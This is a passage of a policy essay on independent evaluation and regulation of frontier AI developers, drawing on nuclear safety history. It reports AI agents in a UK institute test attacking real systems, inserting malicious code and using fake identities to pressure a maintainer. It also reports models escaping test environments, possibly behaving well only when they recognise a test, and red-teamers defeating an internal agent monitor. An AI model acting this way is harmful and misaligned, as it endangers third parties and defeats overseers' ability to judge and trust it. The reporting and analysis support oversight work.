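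The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praised Anthropic for revealing a lot of information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. He added that readers had to presume the company was not silently leaving out the worst, a condition that applies to any self-assessment.

The August report also showed how much these assessments now depend on judgement. Anthropic's best tests of whether a model could do AI research had "saturated", meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer measure how much a new model had improved. Anthropic's own staff therefore had to decide what the remaining evidence meant. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before.

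Testing before public release also misses the period when a developer's own staff are already using the model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. A model with access to a company's systems could do damage there before its public release. METR argued in January 2025 that, for this reason, testing before public release was an inadequate way to manage the risk.

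### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's safety policy has traditionally given release decisions to the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had an internal Safety Advisory Group review the evidence and make a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decided, and a safety committee of the board could overrule them. Either company can therefore stop a release, and its board can require it to do so. But the executives who make the first decision are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.

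Safety staff can warn these executives but cannot always make them act. On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report appeared while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was midway through a speech at a product launch (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That same week Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

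### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish a framework that explains its thresholds, its safeguards and how it makes decisions. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and report how much outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to use any. For models it uses internally, it must send summaries of the risk to the state's emergency services office.

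The company may leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This gives developers a legal reason to be accurate, but someone still has to find out that a statement is misleading. Reports from employees, whom the law protects when they report dangers, may turn out to be the most practical way to do so.

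New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish similar information and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed to remove that ban, the closest either state came to requiring a model to be safe enough before its release.

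The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

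A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally to have independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show that it complies in another way.

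Congress has passed no comparable law. Instead, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

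1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

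Each signatory would therefore have an outside check and a way for bad news to reach the board. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and the outside auditor cannot order companies to do anything. Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text acknowledges that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

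| Rule | Must the developer publish an assessment? | Must an outsider assess the model? | Must anyone outside approve its release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in summary | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, in summary | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can demand the developer's records | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate it | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
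| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A summary, where needed to manage the risk | Normally | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not among the four layers | An outsider assesses the company's controls | No |

None of these rules requires a developer to wait for an outsider's permission. The American state laws mostly require it to explain its own judgement to the public, which is useful only if someone else knows enough to dispute that judgement.

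### The outside assessors

METR is the best-known private evaluator. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It also helps the EU's AI Office and works with the British government's evaluators. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It has its own funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but developers provide the access and free computing credits it uses for much of its research.

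The British government has its own evaluators at the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of its science and technology department. AISI tests released models and sometimes unreleased ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports tests of a pre-release version of an Anthropic model. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test major new models before and after release. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements to get unreleased models, and neither can forbid a release.

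In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. It argues that outsiders should therefore examine the information privately and publish reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who are experts and own no shares in the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team much the same access as its employees have, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

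According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

These terms were new. METR had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an earlier arrangement. Its reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have deleted any part of the review or stopped its publication, though it did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. Still, readers could not have known in advance that Anthropic would not use these powers, and the public might never learn of a review that a company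 had vetoed.

METR's reviews have found weaknesses in developers' assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, citing a survey of staff who used the model. METR said that the survey was too small, offered too few answer choices and could prove little. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own later tests of the model supported this, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

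METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so this check seems to have improved it. It is harder to make sure that a company repairs its systems. In a separate exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to watch for bad behaviour by its internal AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often using other software. The testers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR had not verified this.

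### How fast was research at Anthropic accelerating?

Developers increasingly use AI to build better AI. If this makes research much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of its research. In the public version of its August report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

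METR's staff had access to a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

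On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, those with a clear right answer. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

Much of the public evidence came from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025:

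| Calculation | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years' progress in one year, measured at its earlier pace. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models for the tests less than other companies do.

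A faster pace does not by itself show that AI was responsible. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

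In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the company had understated the acceleration and might have crossed its own threshold by then. One indicator in Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

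The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate. But readers could not tell that the estimate was so close to 2, or that Anthropic thought it might have passed 2. This is a modest failing compared with the AEC's treatment of its own sheep research, and Anthropic did show the fuller version to an outsider, who then told the public.

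### The evidence METR could not publish

METR could not fully explain how it had reached its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether its findings depended on the missing information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

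Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because publishing such information could help other laboratories build dangerous AI faster. But the information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic. Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it was dangerous to publish and how much was merely useful to competitors.

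METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The evidence might therefore not have settled the matter, but this uncertainty is a good reason to let other experts see it. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this prediction without the analysis behind it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer deletions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the assessment. He also supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

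Other limits on METR's work were harder to defend. METR and Anthropic had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have provided one of the few hard measures of how seriously the company takes safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

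METR criticised a company's deletions while acknowledging that doing so could affect its future access to companies. This is some evidence of its independence. Smaller evaluators with less money and weaker reputations might find such criticism harder.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept METR's practical conclusion without agreeing that its August report had been wrong. The timing suggests that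 METR's work had some influence, though the company may already have been moving towards the same decision.

### An incident in the UK institute's own test

Outside assessors can also make mistakes that put other people at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what the models can do.

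Some of the agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false online identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI knew of no harm to anyone, but called the episode "a serious security incident".

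AISI disclosed the incident in early August (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, 6 August). It accepted part of the blame. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up some tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The institute also had not told the models not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI still thought the behaviour went further than it could have expected from these mistakes.

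In its own assessment that October, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not use AISI's mistakes as an excuse. Similar problems had occurred without AISI's involvement. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from tests and then entered outside systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

On 23 October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Its researchers replayed the situation with changes to see what made an attack more or less likely. The model attacked just as often when they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which is evidence against the explanation that it had taken the target for part of the exercise. When asked separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A developer that relied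 on asking its model about right and wrong would therefore have learned little about how it would act.

This result was more informative than the original count of incidents, and AISI could obtain it because it had access to the model and could run the same situation many times. AISI also had an obvious interest in the answer, since its own test setup would look less careless if the fault lay mainly with the model. The finding is more believable because AISI had earlier admitted its own errors and Anthropic agreed that the model had behaved badly.

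AISI also tried newer Claude models, which attacked less often, but their outputs more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic may have made its models better behaved, or the models may have become better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. The lower attack rate alone does not show which explanation is correct, and developers' own tests have the same problem.

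## What does the nuclear history suggest for AI developers?

Most published comparisons between nuclear technology and AI concern weapons treaties or commercial power plants. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, focuses on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, is about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI's Sam Altman has cited as a precedent for regulating AI. Neither examines how DOE regulated itself, so the lessons of DOE's record for AI developers have to be largely inferred.

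### How good is the comparison?

Like the AEC with the Fermi reactor, a developer deciding whether to release a model wants the project to go ahead, holds the test results, and employs many of the people who can interpret them. Safety testing also has both handicaps that Biber described. It can delay a launch, and nobody can count the incidents it prevents.

Both authors warn against taking such comparisons too far. Röhrlich points out that governments controlled most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas companies now drive the development of AI. In one respect, this makes the pressure to go ahead stronger, because DOE never risked losing customers to a rival while it ran another month of tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition gives AI companies a reason to put speed ahead of thorough safety work.

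But private ownership also makes companies easier to discipline. DOE paid for its contractors' accidents, so the contractors had little to lose from them. An AI company would pay a fine out of its own money, so a large enough fine could deter it. California's maximum fine, however, is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that the law's main requirements cover.

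Companies can also lose in court. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry does something else. In a 1932 case, the court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of this standard, although tugboats commonly went without one. An AI developer could therefore be liable for skipping a sensible test that its competitors also skip. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests had no such remedy, because the law protected the government's policy choices from such claims.

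Speed is a bigger problem for the comparison. The Fermi reactor first ran seven years after the company applied to build it, while AI developers replace their models within months, so a reviewer may not finish assessing a model until its successor is in use. But a company can change or withdraw a model on its own computers far more easily than a utility can rebuild a reactor, though it cannot recall a model once it has published the files or thieves have copied them. Vermeer notes that treaties worked mainly by controlling physical things such as uranium, whereas the end products of AI are digital. That difference matters less for a regulator that has to check a handful of known companies in its own country.

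When OSHA and the NRC visited DOE's laboratories in the 1990s, they also had the advantage of rules they already applied to private industry. An AI inspector would have few agreed standards to apply, but the early nuclear regulators were not much better off. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recount that the AEC set out some of the central ideas of reactor safety only in 1973, including the "design-basis accident", an accident that a plant must be able to withstand without harming anyone. The first major study to estimate the probability of severe reactor accidents came in 1975, more than twenty years after Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies. The study overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The United States still regulated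 reactors during those years, though the lack of standards is a reason to expect an AI regulator to make mistakes.

Outsiders can experiment with a publicly released AI model, which the AEC's critics could not do with a plutonium reactor at Hanford. They lose this advantage when a company uses a model only internally. Kierans and colleagues worry that such models could help build their own successors with less and less human supervision, and without regulators knowing.

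The nuclear cases are therefore a good guide to how a developer's judgement might lean towards release, but a poorer guide to how the developer would respond to an outside regulator. There is some reason to expect developers to respond better than DOE did.

### Publishing the safety advice

In 1957 Congress made the AEC publish its advisers' reports on reactor applications. A similar law for AI would require a developer to publish what its safety staff and outside testers had advised before each major release. If the executives went against the advice, they would have to explain why. California now requires summaries, but a company can summarize its own conclusions without revealing that anyone disagreed.

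Publication would mainly help by exposing mistakes sooner. Outsiders caught the errors in the Brookhaven collider papers far sooner than they learned of the AEC's research on sheep. Publication would probably also make executives more careful about overruling a clear warning, but it would not stop them. Work on the Fermi reactor continued after the advisers' letter came out, and Brookhaven ran its collider despite Kent's criticisms.

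The AEC's licensing chief objected in 1957 that his staff would write less candidly for publication. This objection is probably stronger for AI companies, whose staff would know that competitors and lawyers were reading and might raise their most serious doubts only in conversation. It is hard to tell how often this would happen, because unwritten warnings leave no record. As a compromise, companies could publish the advice some months after the release, though that would be too late to affect the decision.

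Some of the advice would also contain information that could help criminals. A developer would have good reason to remove it, but should not be the only judge of what to remove, as Anthropic was when it cut most of METR's best evidence. An outside body could read the full text and certify that the deletions were necessary.

### An advisory board

Röhrlich observes that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Congress did much the same in 1988 when it empowered the Safety Board to advise DOE but not to give it orders. An AI version would be a board of experts with no financial ties to developers and a legal right to see their models, test results and internal warnings. It would publish its recommendations, and the developer's chief executive would have to accept or reject them in writing.

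The right of access would be the most valuable part of a similar board for AI, because outside evaluators such as METR now need the company's permission. The Safety Board's record also suggests that such a board would notice problems that busy managers had stopped seeing, as the Safety Board's staff did at the Y-12 plant.

A board would have much more trouble getting companies to fix the problems it found. DOE often took years to carry out recommendations it had accepted, and an AI company might release several new models in that time.

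A board without enforcement powers also needs cooperation from those it oversees and support from those who appoint it. By 2026 the Safety Board had neither, with one member left and DOE refusing some of its requests. Congress could better protect an AI board by letting members stay until their successors arrive and by making fines automatic for companies that withhold information. The board would still struggle to find independent members, because many people who understand the most advanced AI models work for the companies that build them. The NRC had similar trouble finding advisers without ties to DOE.

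### Trial inspections

Congress could also try out regulation before making it permanent. Officials from a proposed AI regulator would spend several months inside a few companies, applying draft rules as though they were binding. They would record which rules made sense, what each company would have to change and what that would cost.

For AI, the trial might be most useful for improving the rules. The NRC found one gap in its rules at Oak Ridge. A new AI regulator would probably find many more, and it would be better to find them before companies faced penalties.

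The DOE trials also had flaws that an AI trial should avoid. DOE chose volunteers whose facilities were already safe, supplied its own cost figures and rewrote a joint report. An AI trial would need to include the companies with the most capable models, whether or not they volunteered, and cover models in internal use. The inspectors should publish their findings themselves and check the companies' cost estimates.

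But a trial can replace a decision, as it did at DOE. That would be worse for AI, because the trial's results might be out of date before Congress finished discussing them. Congress could reduce this risk by passing the permanent law first, with a fixed starting date, and using the trial only to revise the rules. Companies would then have a reason to finish the trial quickly and make it informative.

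### Licensing

Under full licensing, a developer would need a regulator's approval before releasing a model above some level of capability. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system. They think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although no law now requires developers to wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

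Licensing would let the regulator refuse permission, which none of the other remedies would do. If the process included public hearings, critics could also question the developer's experts, as opponents of the AEC did over emergency cooling. But the value of a licence depends on the quality of the review. The AEC approved the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts, and the NRC licensed Three Mile Island with safety questions unresolved.

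The nuclear cases also suggest that a regulator should review a company's plans before the company starts training a leading AI model. Training is expensive, so a regulator that first saw the model just before its release would find it as hard to demand major changes as the NRC did with nearly finished reactors.

Kierans and colleagues prefer voluntary certification. A federal body would certify companies that documented their safety work thoroughly, and certified companies would get a cap on their liability, as in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. A low cap would also bring AI companies closer to the position of DOE's contractors, which would give up one of the main advantages of dealing with private companies.

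The hardest problem for licensing, as the experience of Anthropic and AISI shows, is that current tests cannot reliably distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. A regulator with poor tests might approve nearly everything, or it might refuse models that would have done a lot of good. If it refused them, Devanney's complaint that nuclear regulators are too cautious could apply to AI regulators as well.

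A regulator could license the company instead of each model. The NRC thought that a single broad licence could cover all the radioactive materials at the Berkeley laboratory. An AI licence could require a company to monitor its models, report incidents and be able to shut a model down quickly. The regulator would review a new model separately only if it differed greatly from earlier ones. This would be faster than approving every release, but it would leave more decisions to the developer.

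### The auditors due by 31 December

GAO's five criteria for a good overseer can be applied to the new White House accord. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the deadlines as part of a "nonbinding" deal. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

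| GAO's criterion | What the accord provides | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The auditor is outside the company, but the company hires it | Partly |
| Technical expertise | This depends on whom each company hires | Too early to say |
| Ability to perform reviews and require action | The auditor assesses the company's controls; a board committee is supposed to make sure the company acts | Partly |
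| Enforcement authority | The auditor cannot order or fine anyone | No |
| Public access | The accord's four layers do not include publishing the auditor's findings | No |

This is better than DOE's internal oversight office, which fell short on every criterion in 2008, because the auditor will at least come from outside the organisation it assesses. But an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, much as DOE's field staff did when they hoped for jobs with the contractors. The companies also have less than four weeks to choose an auditor, which favours firms they already know.

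Two inexpensive changes would help most. Someone other than the company could choose the auditor, and the auditor could publish its conclusions without the company's permission. The auditor would still have no power to enforce them, but customers, investors and Congress would know what it had found.

An auditor can fail several of these criteria and still be useful, as METR probably was when Anthropic reconsidered its threshold for accelerating research.

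### Should the evaluator also build or promote AI?

A government evaluator can have its own conflict of interest if it also promotes the technology it regulates, but some writers see this combination as an advantage. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argue that the United States, facing a rival great power, needs clear, central regulation that "encourages the positive commercial development" of AI. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies into nuclear power under a single federal regulator. They credit it with helping the country to lead in nuclear technology safely.

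They have a point about clarity, since a company can follow one set of federal rules more easily than fifty sets of state rules. But the single regulator of 1954, the AEC, also had a duty to promote the industry, and the NRC has since been just as central without one. The history therefore supports having a central regulator more than it supports giving that regulator the job of encouraging the industry.

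Governments may both regulate and promote a technology. Röhrlich writes that President Eisenhower's proposal for an international atomic agency was meant both to limit the spread of weapons and to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks. She thinks countries that write the rules for a technology are usually also trying to lead in it.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that DOE evaluate AI. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give DOE 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever DOE needed, including a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training). Within 360 days DOE would recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing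 requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A developer that refused to cooperate could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That is far more power than the Safety Board has ever had. But a developer would only have to take part in the tests, so it could receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The ban would also apply only when a company gave outsiders access, so the company could keep using a dangerous model internally. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation, and noted that it provided no new money.

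DOE has relevant strengths, including laboratories that already handle secret information and some of the world's most powerful computers. But it also builds AI. DOE's Genesis Mission combines the national laboratories' computers, data and AI capabilities in one system, which aims to secure American leadership in AI, according to the department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DOE would therefore be testing other developers' models while trying to make its own programme succeed. It would have access to their most valuable secrets, and it might be reluctant to criticise a company whose help it needed.

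The bill applies to anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". This would probably leave out models that DOE built for its own research, just as the 1954 Act exempted the AEC's own reactors. DOE's recent handling of private reactors is another reason for doubt. Senators could have found an evaluator with less of a conflict of interest, but an earlier proposal had the same problem. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Congress never passed, would have given DOE $2.4 billion a year to develop AI and also told it to evaluate the risks, according to AGORA's summary.

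The argument for DOE is much stronger when the danger is nuclear, because only people who know weapons secrets can tell whether a model has revealed one. The ATOMIC Act, which Maloy and Jacobs proposed in 2026, would have DOE's laboratories test large developers' models for nuclear risks before public release. One of Maloy's aides said this was research and "not putting guardrails" on AI, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). DOE could test the models as a technical adviser while another agency decided what to do about the results. The NRC has long depended on DOE's laboratories in a similar way, though this poses some risk to the NRC's independence.

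The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Nearly a year later, its sponsors were still asking the Senate's leaders for a vote, telling them that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

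By December the leading proposals in Congress had moved the job from DOE to the Commerce Department:

| Proposal | Who would test the models? | Who could stop one? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | DOE | Nobody, if the developer takes part in the testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new Commerce regulator, by refusing approval |
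| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government, though there would be no binding federal safety standards |

Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, but would not cover routine testing (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

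Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three new bills, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Their main worry is the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

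The Commerce Department is a better choice than DOE because it has no programme to build AI on the scale of DOE's. But one of its main jobs is promoting American business, so the new regulator would have to be well insulated from the rest of the department. The early signs from Commerce's existing AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, are not encouraging. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, which is meant to be independent, had been told to report informally to a White House office. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June that would give the centre a basis in law, but legal status alone would not protect its staff from this kind of pressure.

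Guerra and Khlaaf show how strong that pressure can be. They warn that governments are already reducing the independence of nuclear regulators so that companies can build reactors faster to power AI, and justifying this by citing an AI arms race. Some AI companies are also investing in the nuclear firms that will supply their data centres. A new AI regulator would face this pressure from the start, without the fifty years the NRC had to build up its staff and reputation.
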